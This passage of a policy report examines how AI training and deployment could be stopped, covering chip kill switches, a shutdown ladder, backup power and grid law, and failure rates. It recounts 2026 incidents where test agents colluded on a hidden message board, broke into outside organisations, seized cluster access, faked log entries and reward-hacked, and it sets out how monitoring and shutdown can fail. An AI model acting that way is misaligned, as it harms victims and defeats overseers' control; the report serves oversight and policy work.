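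The usual reply to fears about hidden functions is to let outsiders inspect the chips. NVIDIA's post argues mostly against features that are secret or that work without the user's consent, but designers could publish the circuits of a licensing system. Petrie proposes that auditors check the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of the finished chips. Petrie and Aarne favour an open-source guarantee processor partly because it would be simple enough for outsiders to examine. Such audits could reassure customers that the switch does only what its designers claim, but they would not satisfy customers who object to any foreign control over their chips.

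NVIDIA also lists uses that a kill switch could disrupt, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. A rule covering only data-centre AI chips would spare most of these, except any that rely on software in a data centre.

### What exists today

The H100 already has several of the parts that firmware licensing needs, including signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions. Companies also already sell licences for chip functions. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of Intel's chips. But Intel's customers have much less to gain from breaking the system than a state whose AI programme depended on it. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic firmware version would take about three months to develop, but there seems to be no published prototype for an AI chip.

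The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, proposed a security module that would stop a data-centre chip from working unless it had valid firmware and, where required, a current licence. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), versions of this technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

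FlexHEG has a prototype that demonstrates detailed monitoring of power use, but not a guarantee processor that can stop an AI chip inside a secure enclosure. Embedded off-switches have advanced less. Petrie's 2025 paper reports no test chip, and its transistor count comes from published designs for the separate parts. His profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists building hardware off-switches among his current projects at the Future of Life Institute, but gives no results.

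NVIDIA now sells what the press calls a kill switch. Lacsina (2026) reports in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* that NVIDIA's Sentry platform can quarantine AI agents within milliseconds when they cross security boundaries. Sentry acts much faster than an expiring licence, but it is meant to contain misbehaving software, not to stop an operator from using its chips.

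Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, found no widely documented case in which a company such as NVIDIA, AMD or Intel had acknowledged responding to an export-control violation by disabling chips it had sold, though some people suspect that chipmakers already have this ability. The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids them, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be construed as requiring them.

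ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would go further by requiring chips to have an active licence to run. Firmware could probably meet this requirement first, but the bill would have to set how long each licence lasts, which would determine how quickly a shutdown could take effect.

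## Stopping a training run, a cluster or a data centre from outside the chip

Operators don't need special chips to stop AI work. They can end a program, withdraw its access to other systems, disconnect the network or switch off the power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arrange such measures as a ladder for dealing with an AI system that has escaped human control in the United States:

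1. The developer, or the company using the model, notices the problem through monitoring.
2. The developer or a cloud provider disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials (the passwords, keys and accounts that give it access to other systems).
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities make network companies disconnect the facility.
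6. A utility, a grid operator or the government cuts the facility's connection to the electricity grid.

Cutting the grid connection is the last step on the ladder because it is the least precise and most disruptive measure. Feldgoise and colleagues sort interventions by the level of technology they act on, and each level has narrow and broad options. A network company can block one internet address or many connections at once, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A measure's place on the ladder is therefore only a rough guide to how much disruption it causes. Unplugging one rack of servers might affect far fewer people than shutting down a popular model everywhere.

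The table lists the main routes in order of bluntness. The times are rough estimates, counted from when someone with control decides to act, and assume the equipment works.

| Route, with its rung on the ladder | Who controls it | Likely time | What else stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the job (3) | The operator's engineers or a cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Usually nothing | The job restarts, or copies run elsewhere |
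| Revoke credentials (2) | The developer or a cloud provider | Minutes to about an hour | Other programs using the same accounts | The system has credentials nobody knows about |
| Cut the network (2 or 5) | The operator, or outside network companies | Minutes for the operator, longer for several companies | All the site's online services | Someone misses a link, or work continues inside |
| Shut down servers (4) | The data centre's operator | Minutes remotely, hours by hand | Everything on those servers | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
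| Cut site power (4) | The operator's facilities staff | Minutes | Cooling and other tenants | Batteries or generators stay on |
| Cut the grid connection (6) | The utility or grid operator | Minutes, once it has legal authority | Possibly neighbouring customers | Backup power takes over |

### Ending the job and revoking credentials

An engineer ends a job by cancelling it in the scheduler. Common schedulers first send the program a signal to exit, then end it by force if it is still running after a set time, often 30 seconds. Operators of large runs set jobs to restart automatically because chips fail often, so the engineer has to cancel the restart too. An AI agent with access to the scheduler could also submit the job again under another name, so the method for stopping a model must not depend on any system that the model can alter.

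Revoking credentials leaves the model running but limits what it can do elsewhere. Revocation can take a while to have full effect, since some access tokens remain valid until they expire, often after about an hour. It also works only for known credentials, and Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators.

They give an example of how the lower rungs could fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines, so it can't shut the agent down. The agent has also created so many new credentials that nobody has a complete list. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring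 shows nothing wrong.

The paper argues that such failures are linked. A capable system could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. It would be a mistake to multiply the estimated chances of each rung failing, as if the failures were independent.

### Orderly and hard stops

An orderly stop of a training run has three steps:

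1. The chips finish the current training step, which takes up to about 20 seconds at Meta's scale.
2. They save a checkpoint, which might take a few more seconds.
3. The operator ends the job and powers down the servers.

A hard stop ends the run immediately and loses all work since the last checkpoint. If the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a stop at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 25,000 chip-hours on 100,000 chips. An orderly stop that took 30 seconds to save a checkpoint first would use about 800 chip-hours.

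At $2 per chip-hour, 25,000 chip-hours would cost $50,000, or 0.05% of the cost of a $100 million run, so lost training is a poor reason to delay a stop in a real emergency. Losing evidence is a bigger problem, because a hard stop erases the chips' memory. That memory may hold the best record of what an AI agent was doing, which investigators would want to know before allowing a restart.

But an orderly stop relies on the run's own software and gives the system another half-minute to act. If investigators suspect that the system has tampered with that software, a hard stop is safer. An operator could also combine the two by cutting the outside network, starting an orderly stop, and then cutting the power if the job has not ended within a minute.

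A model answering customers needs a different shutdown procedure. Its weights don't change, so there is no new checkpoint to save. The operator would refuse new requests and let existing ones finish, unless they were part of the danger. Agents stopped partway through a task might leave a payment or a database update half done.

Customers would also need a backup if a shutdown cut off their AI service. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that small companies are more exposed because they often depend on the same few models. He recommends that businesses list which of their processes use AI and which provider each uses. A second provider would help if the emergency involved only one model, but not if officials shut down a data centre that both providers used.

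### Why a power cut doesn't destroy the weights

Checkpoints survive a power cut because they are stored on flash drives or magnetic disks, which, unlike high-bandwidth memory, hold data without electricity. Operators may also keep copies in other buildings.

To make a shutdown last, the authorities would therefore have to control the checkpoints as well as the chips. They could seal the storage or, if the files are encrypted, take custody of the keys. Deleting the checkpoints would destroy evidence, and it wouldn't help if someone had another copy.

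### Cutting the network

A data centre usually has several outside connections, so that one damaged cable doesn't take it offline. Its operator can disable them all from its own equipment. If the operator refuses, officials have to go to the internet providers, the exchanges where networks meet and the owner of the building. Colgan and colleagues warn that one missed connection could keep an agent online, and that the legal powers to compel these companies are unsuitable or untested.

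Disconnecting a site from the outside network prevents an agent there from attacking other organisations and stops the weights from leaving over the network. The chips still work, however, and a training run can continue if its data is already on site. To stall the run, the operator would also have to cut the internal network that the chips use to exchange gradients.

The order of these steps matters because engineers may control the servers over the same network they are disconnecting. If they disconnect it first, they could lock themselves out and have to send people into the building. A separate management network avoids this but gives intruders another possible way in.

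### Shutting down servers and cutting site power

Most servers have a small controller that can turn them off remotely, even when the operating system no longer responds. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight chips per server, has 12,500 servers, and software could send the shutdown command to all of them within minutes. If the controllers failed or the operator no longer trusted them, 20 technicians taking one minute per server would need more than ten hours to turn the servers off by hand.

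Cutting power to the building is faster than visiting each server, but backup batteries make it more complicated than opening one breaker. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the common designs. Some data centres use large battery systems of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) each, while others put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks beside the servers.

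A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 MW, so it would need 20 to 50 of the large systems or at least 25,000 of the small ones. If the batteries are in the racks, the servers can keep running for a while after staff cut the building's supply, so the shutdown procedure must also switch off the batteries' output.

Cutting all of a site's power would also stop the cooling and could affect companies with no connection to the emergency. Colgan and colleagues give the example of a dangerous agent running on one firm's servers in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their own servers. Switching off only that firm's racks would cause much less harm, provided the agent hadn't spread to other tenants' machines.

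### One training site, many copies in use

A large training run is usually easier to stop than a finished model. The run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so most of the chips are normally at one site or a few. The operator only has to cancel one job, even if the run is spread over several data centres or can continue without some of its chips, as Meta's can.

Copies of a finished model run independently, so shutting down one leaves the rest working. Two eight-H100 servers together have enough memory for the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1, with some working space. A large training cluster of 100,000 chips could therefore run about 6,000 copies.

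Colgan and colleagues point out that sites that can run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that can train one. Sixteen H100s need only about 16 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to detect. The machines may also be abroad, where US officials can't order a shutdown. Their analysis covers only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

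### How backup power keeps a site running

When the grid fails, batteries take over at once and supply the servers until generators start. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel that keeps producing electricity while a diesel engine starts. These backups would also keep the chips running if the grid supply were cut as an emergency shutdown.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, has recorded three large transfers to backup power in northern Virginia.

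NERC's review covers an incident on 10 July 2024. A part failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. This caused six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. During the faults, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand then left the grid, although no utility had disconnected it. Data Center Dynamics reports that 60 data centres were involved.

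Most of the sites switched because their control systems were set to move them to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute and keep them there until staff reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third disturbance and stayed off the grid for hours.

A similar transfer followed in February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The largest transfer came on 22 July 2026, after another line failed. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

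These events are strong evidence that backup systems can take over at very large scale within seconds. They don't show how long the sites could have kept running, which depends on their fuel supply. Officials could block deliveries, but they would have to wait for the tanks to run dry.

Backup power also makes a shutdown harder to confirm. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions officials must answer before ordering a shutdown. A utility's meter would read zero at a disconnected site even if all its chips were running on generators. Officials would have to check the generators, the building's heat output or the servers themselves.

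In early 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that industrial diesel backup generators at data centres and similar facilities could produce 35 gigawatts, according to Fortune (2026). That is enough for 350 clusters of 100,000 H100s, at 100 MW each, although many of the generators are at sites that don't run AI.

Some new data centres won't have a grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt site in West Texas that would run on its own gas-fired power. Microsoft and Chevron are planning one of about 2 gigawatts nearby. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines already power the expansion of SpaceXAI's data centre. At an off-grid site, officials would need to shut down the generators or cut off their gas supply.

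### What a sudden disconnection does to the grid

Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously. When a lot of demand disappears suddenly, power stations briefly produce too much electricity, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal level, which is 60 hertz in the United States. The voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. The grid loses the same demand whether the data centres shut down or switch to generators, so an attempt to stop the chips could disturb the grid even if the chips keep running.

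In July 2024 the grid's frequency reached 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC found no serious danger that time but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

Two years later the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. According to Wharton, the first transfers to backup power raised the voltage, which set off a chain reaction by pushing more data centres onto backup. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. The grid has therefore coped with every event so far, including one more than twice the size of the 2024 loss.

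Disconnecting one cluster of 100,000 H100s would remove only about 100 MW of load, one fifteenth of the 2024 loss. The danger would come from officials disconnecting many sites at once because they didn't know which one was running the agent. Wharton's slides cite figures from Dominion, the local utility, showing that northern Virginia's two main groups of data centres draw about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW at their separate peaks. Disconnecting both at peak demand would remove about two thirds more load than the July 2026 event did.

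Grid operators could prepare for a planned disconnection and do it in stages. Cutting 500 MW every five minutes, for example, would take about an hour for both groups. This would strain the grid less but give an agent an hour to move to a site that still had power. NERC also recommends that operators agree in advance how quickly large users may reconnect.

Later guidance has mostly tried to keep data centres on the grid. After the 2026 event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said data centres were disconnecting too early. NERC has published a voluntary guideline, according to the think tank IFP, and issued what Public Citizen describes as a Level 3 alert about data centres. In January, NERC (2026) announced that it had also reviewed similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines.

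According to Wharton, NERC was on track to send its first binding standards for large computing sites to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) by 31 December 2026. They would cover connection requirements and the data that engineers need to model the sites. Rules on how large a disturbance a site must tolerate before disconnecting from the grid should follow in 2027.

NERC's draft rules would register the owners and operators of computing sites that use at least 50 MW and have a high-voltage connection. The rules aren't meant for stopping AI, but officials could use the register in an emergency to find out whom to call. It would miss many smaller sites, since 50 MW is enough to power about 50,000 H100s.

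### Who can legally order a power cut

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an AI system quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the laws governing the grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI system could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

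Existing emergency powers were written for electricity shortages. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article. Disconnecting a customer, such as a data centre, is a very different kind of order.

The US Department of Energy has recently used emergency orders to let the grid operator PJM move data centres onto their own generators. It issued one order during a cold snap in January 2026, covering factories as well, to free electricity for households and hospitals (Bloomberg, *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households*, 2026). It granted PJM similar authority during a period of extreme heat (E&E News, *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*). PJM has also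 proposed a registry of large users and a permanent way to move them onto backup power in emergencies (Spotlight PA, 2026). These measures relieve the grid without interrupting the computing, so they would do little to stop a dangerous AI system.

It is also unclear which level of government would have authority. States have traditionally regulated electricity sales to final customers. When the Department of Energy argued that FERC could set connection rules for data centres, former FERC chairman Mark Christie told Law360 that this would be a great intrusion on state authority. A federal order to disconnect one customer would probably face the same objection.

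In a disaster that threatened the whole country, officials might ignore these limits. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, where companies and judges would still expect the government to follow normal procedures. They think a court order is the realistic route in that case, because it could require the data centre's operator to shut down everything on site, including the generators. Cutting the grid connection is at best a weak backup.

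A court order takes time, and people may first disagree about whether the system is out of control. Officials could prepare by identifying the right court, the evidence it would want and the staff at each large site who know how to switch off the backup power. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who may order a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

### Planning for a system that has spread

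*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, urges governments to strengthen the security of model weights. It also recommends that governments and developers build safety into systems from the start. Protecting the weights would make shutdown easier, because an agent that can't copy its weights to other sites has fewer places to run.

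RAND has also run four exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Such exercises can show whether officials would agree on a response, but testing whether an operator could find and switch off every battery in a data centre would take a drill at a working site.

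Once a rogue AI system has spread around the world, the remaining options are drastic. In November 2025, Vermeer, also at RAND, examined three: shutting down the global internet, using specialised AI tools against the system, and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse can damage electronics over a very wide area, including those that hospitals and emergency services need.

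*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Shutdown plans can help only in the costly cases. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience by reducing the number of systems an AI could attack.

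## False stops, failed stops and late stops

A shutdown system can stop chips when nobody needs it to (a false stop) or leave them running after someone has ordered a stop (a failed stop). It can also work correctly but stop the chips too late (a late stop). Other industries measure these risks. For example, the international standard IEC 61508 grades industrial shutdown systems partly by how likely they are to fail when needed. There seem to be no published failure rates for AI shutdown, so the calculations of false and failed stops below use assumed ones. The evidence on late stops is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic published timelines of several incidents in 2026.

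### How often chips fail anyway

Meta's Llama 3.1 run had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Epoch AI calculates from this that a GPU fails about once every 50,000 hours, which is once every three hours across a cluster of that size. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have 48 failures a day, and a million would have one every three minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give a newer figure for 100,000 GPUs at Meta of one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of fault, so the higher figure isn't evidence that chips have become less reliable. Epoch AI also warns that new hardware fails more often and that manufacturers rarely publish their failure rates.

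Operators cope by keeping spare servers running. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of a million GPUs would need about 480 spares, less than 0.4% of its servers, if each replacement took a day.

If an off-switch wrongly stopped one or two chips a day, those stops would be hard to notice among 80 ordinary failures. The switch would therefore need to record why it stopped each chip. Otherwise, engineers might replace working chips and never find the fault in the switch.

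### False stops caused by an off-switch

If one security block in Petrie's embedded off-switch wrongly shut down, the whole chip could produce faulty results because, as he notes, any broken part makes the overall computation faulty.

Suppose each chip has 10,000 blocks, and each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing in this way. A cluster of 100,000 chips has a billion blocks, so about 1,000 would fail each year, or 2.7 a day. This would add only about 3% to the 80 ordinary failures a day. At a chance of one in 100,000, the blocks would cause 27 stops a day and increase failures by a third.

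A chipmaker could test for this before selling the chips. If it ran 300 chips for a year and none of their three million blocks failed, it could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. The test wouldn't reveal faults that appear only as chips age, but it would cost much less than finding the problem in a working cluster.

Even the lower rate would waste a noticeable amount of training time. If every chip in a run has to restart after each failure, and this takes ten minutes, 1,000 extra stops would waste about a week of training a year. Meta's fault-tolerant system takes three minutes, which would reduce the loss to about two days.

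A fault in a shared licence server could do more damage, because it would affect the spare chips too. A server that works 99.9% of the time is out of service for almost nine hours a year. Licences that last for days would keep most chips running through an outage of that length, but a chip loses the rest of its licence whenever it restarts. If each of the 80 daily failures made staff restart an eight-chip server, the cluster would lose 640 chips a day until the licence server recovered, or about 2% of its chips after three days. The others would all stop when their licences ran out.

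Other operators that used the same licence server would also lose the use of their chips, and so would companies that only run finished models. One failed chip would hardly affect those companies, because other copies of the model would keep answering customers.

### The chance that a stop fails

An operator soon notices when a working chip breaks. A shutdown system might go unused for years, so it can break without anyone noticing until an emergency. Regular tests reduce this risk. If faults appear at a steady rate, and each test finds all of them so that staff can repair them at once, then:

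chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests. It then stays hidden for half the interval.

If a site's shutdown system develops a fault once every 50 years on average and the site tests it yearly, the system would have a 1% chance of failing when someone needs it. Quarterly tests would reduce this to 0.25%. IEC 61508 has four grades for rarely used systems, and 1% is the boundary between the lowest two.

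The tests also have to be thorough. A test might send the shutdown command and check for a reply without checking that the chips have stopped. If quarterly tests missed a tenth of all faults, those faults would build up over the life of the system. Its average chance of failure over ten years would be about 1.2%, higher than with yearly tests that caught every fault.

The risk grows when several sites have to stop together. If 50 independent sites each have a 1% chance of failing to stop, all 50 will stop only about 60% of the time. With quarterly tests, that rises to 88%. Reaching 99% would require testing every site about once a week.

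A failed stop at one site does little harm if all the sites share one fully synchronised training run. It matters much more if each site runs copies of a finished model, because an AI agent that is trying to stay online might need only one copy.

### Faults that affect several systems at once

The 60% figure depends on the assumption that sites fail independently, but sites often share software, suppliers, signing keys and staff.

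Suppose an operator can stop a site either by ending its jobs or by cutting its power, and each method has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both methods fail is 0.01%. But if a tenth of each method's failures have a cause that also disables the other, that chance rises about tenfold, to roughly 0.1%.

Shared faults matter even more across many sites. If 50 sites fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail at once is less than one in ten billion. But if they share a control program that has a 0.1% chance of failing, all 50 could fail together once in a thousand emergencies. Testing the equipment at each site more often wouldn't help, because the fault is in the shared program.

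Epoch AI's analysis of backups shows how much depends on this assumption. It calculates that keeping three copies of training data instead of two, each on a different server, makes losing every copy about four million times less likely. But the calculation leaves out fires, earthquakes and power cuts, any of which could destroy several copies at once.

The AI system itself can also be the shared cause, as Colgan and colleagues warn. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Any stop command that relied on that cluster would have gone through machines the agents could alter. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI recommends using several independent controls and not assuming that any one of them is fully robust.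 An independent way to stop the chips would need its own accounts and network, and preferably different software.

### What it costs to test a shutdown

At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for an hour would cost $200,000. Four tests a year would use less than 0.05% of the cluster's time, and weekly tests about 0.6%. An operator could afford this for a training cluster, but if the cluster were serving a finished model, customers would lose service during each test. A restart may take much longer than the stop, especially if some servers don't come back on.

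Operators could test the off-switch on each server while it is out of use for maintenance, at almost no extra cost. Epoch AI reports that during the Llama run, Meta made updates roughly once a day, updating a few servers at a time and returning them to the cluster. But testing servers in small groups would not show whether the central control program could stop all of them together, so operators would still need some full drills.

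### How late the stops came in 2026

A stop can be late because nobody notices the danger, because people take too long to decide, or because the shutdown itself is slow. The incidents of 2026 involved the first two problems more than the third.

In the best-documented case, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

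OpenAI had warnings well before this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled security incidents didn't know how significant these findings were. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another alarm on 5 July led to two days of repairs, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

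The alarm that finally led to a shutdown came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI soon began stopping the evaluations. By the next day it had connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely.

Finishing the shutdown took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another, little-used version. OpenAI missed it for six days despite having full access to its own computers and strong reasons to find the remaining copies. A regulator would probably find it harder to confirm that every copy had stopped.

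OpenAI's shutdown also didn't end the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. An off-switch that worked in a second would not have helped, because nobody would have used it in time.

OpenAI took much longer to notice an earlier break-in. On 18 June, US time, one of its agents accessed non-public data in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learnt of this in August. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September,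 at an address for public tip-offs. Staff didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator took nine days to find out.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more of the facts before telling those affected. He now thinks it is better to send a warning with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Acting on partial information would also be a sensible rule for emergency shutdown, since the facts are rarely complete during an incident.

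Anthropic found its own incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The company began a review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. Pre-release audits had not warned Anthropic that the models could behave this badly.

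| Incident | Time before the company noticed | Time to stop the work | Time to tell the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8 days from the start of the break-in | About 1 day for the evaluations, 10 days for the last copy | About 1 day after the alarm, though the victim already knew |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | Not published | At least 29 days after the company noticed |
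| Three organisations (Anthropic) | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Same day | 3 days after it had identified all the incidents |

### Faster alarms and more false ones

Both companies now aim to react much sooner. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe cases.

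This rule accepts some false stops to avoid late ones. If a company had 20 false alarms a week and staff could explain 95% of them in time, it would still pause work unnecessarily about once a week. Staff who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

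An hour may still be too long. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was online. The software registry's automatic security system removed it, and Anthropic learnt of it only later. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its evaluations that can block a suspicious action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. In a fast-moving incident, a narrow automatic stop like this seems more useful than shutting down a whole cluster after an hour of discussion.

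OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. At that rate, a company running its models on 50,000 chips would need the equivalent of another 10,000 to monitor them.

OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour before testing them on past events, so they may do less well on an incident that looks different.

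### What the logs did and did not reveal

In all these cases, the companies already had logs that could have revealed the problem. Anthropic found its three incidents within about a day of starting to search. It says that until then it had checked most evaluations only by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling works poorly for events this rare. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of them, and one who read 10% would have had a 47% chance. Random inspection can catch a large training run because it leaves evidence on thousands of chips, but a dangerous agent might leave evidence in only one transcript.

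Searching everything is possible but takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI is using about 7,000 GPUs to search around 50 petabytes of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. The company has told over 100 organisations about incidents. Its review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times, so some of the evidence was many months old before anyone searched it.

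METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can learn with good access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could follow the agents' reasoning, see how the agents divided the work, and trace most messages to the agents that wrote them.

The transcripts were incomplete, however, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most were missing small parts, and none gave the times of individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, where an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no sign that agents had managed to delete or edit records afterwards, but couldn't rule this out, partly because agents had gained control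 of OpenAI systems before staff copied the message board.

METR also had to rely on one of the models involved in the attack to read most of the material. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A verifier checking thousands of training records could have the same difficulty.

Tamper-evident hardware could have helped with some of these problems. If a separate device had hashed and timestamped every log entry as it arrived, METR would have known the order of events and whether anyone had changed the entries later. To catch entries that were false from the start, investigators would need a second record from outside the agent's environment, such as a log of the commands the servers actually ran.

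Snapshots of chip memory would probably not have raised an alarm either, because the chips were running models that OpenAI knew about, in tests it had started itself. A snapshot could have shown which model was in memory, but not that its agents were attacking another company. Evidence collected to enforce a limit on training is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring what a model does.

### What the training pauses showed

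After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research whenever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some had not resumed by the end of August.

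These pauses are good evidence that large companies can interrupt valuable training when they want to. They are weak evidence about emergency shutdown, because the companies chose the timing and decided separately which work could continue. Neither has published how long its systems took to stop after the decision. The public also has to rely on the companies' statements that the training stopped, since METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response.

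Anthropic had also discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview in February, after seeing signs that the model was learning to get rewards without doing its tasks properly. It went back to a checkpoint from before the problem began. An operator that kept only its last three half-hourly checkpoints could not have done this. Requiring operators to keep older checkpoints would therefore help them repair a damaged run and give verifiers a history to check.

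The decision to restart can matter as much as the decision to stop. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July after fixing the faults it knew about, but before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve a restart.

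## Readiness, time to deploy, and the research still needed

Companies can already stop their own training runs and search their own logs, but most of the hardware that would convince a distrustful verifier exists only as designs or small prototypes. In two 2026 papers, researchers try to judge how far the methods have come. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten ask which parts of an international agreement would fail first as the number of chips needed for dangerous training falls.

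### How Ansari rates 20 mechanisms

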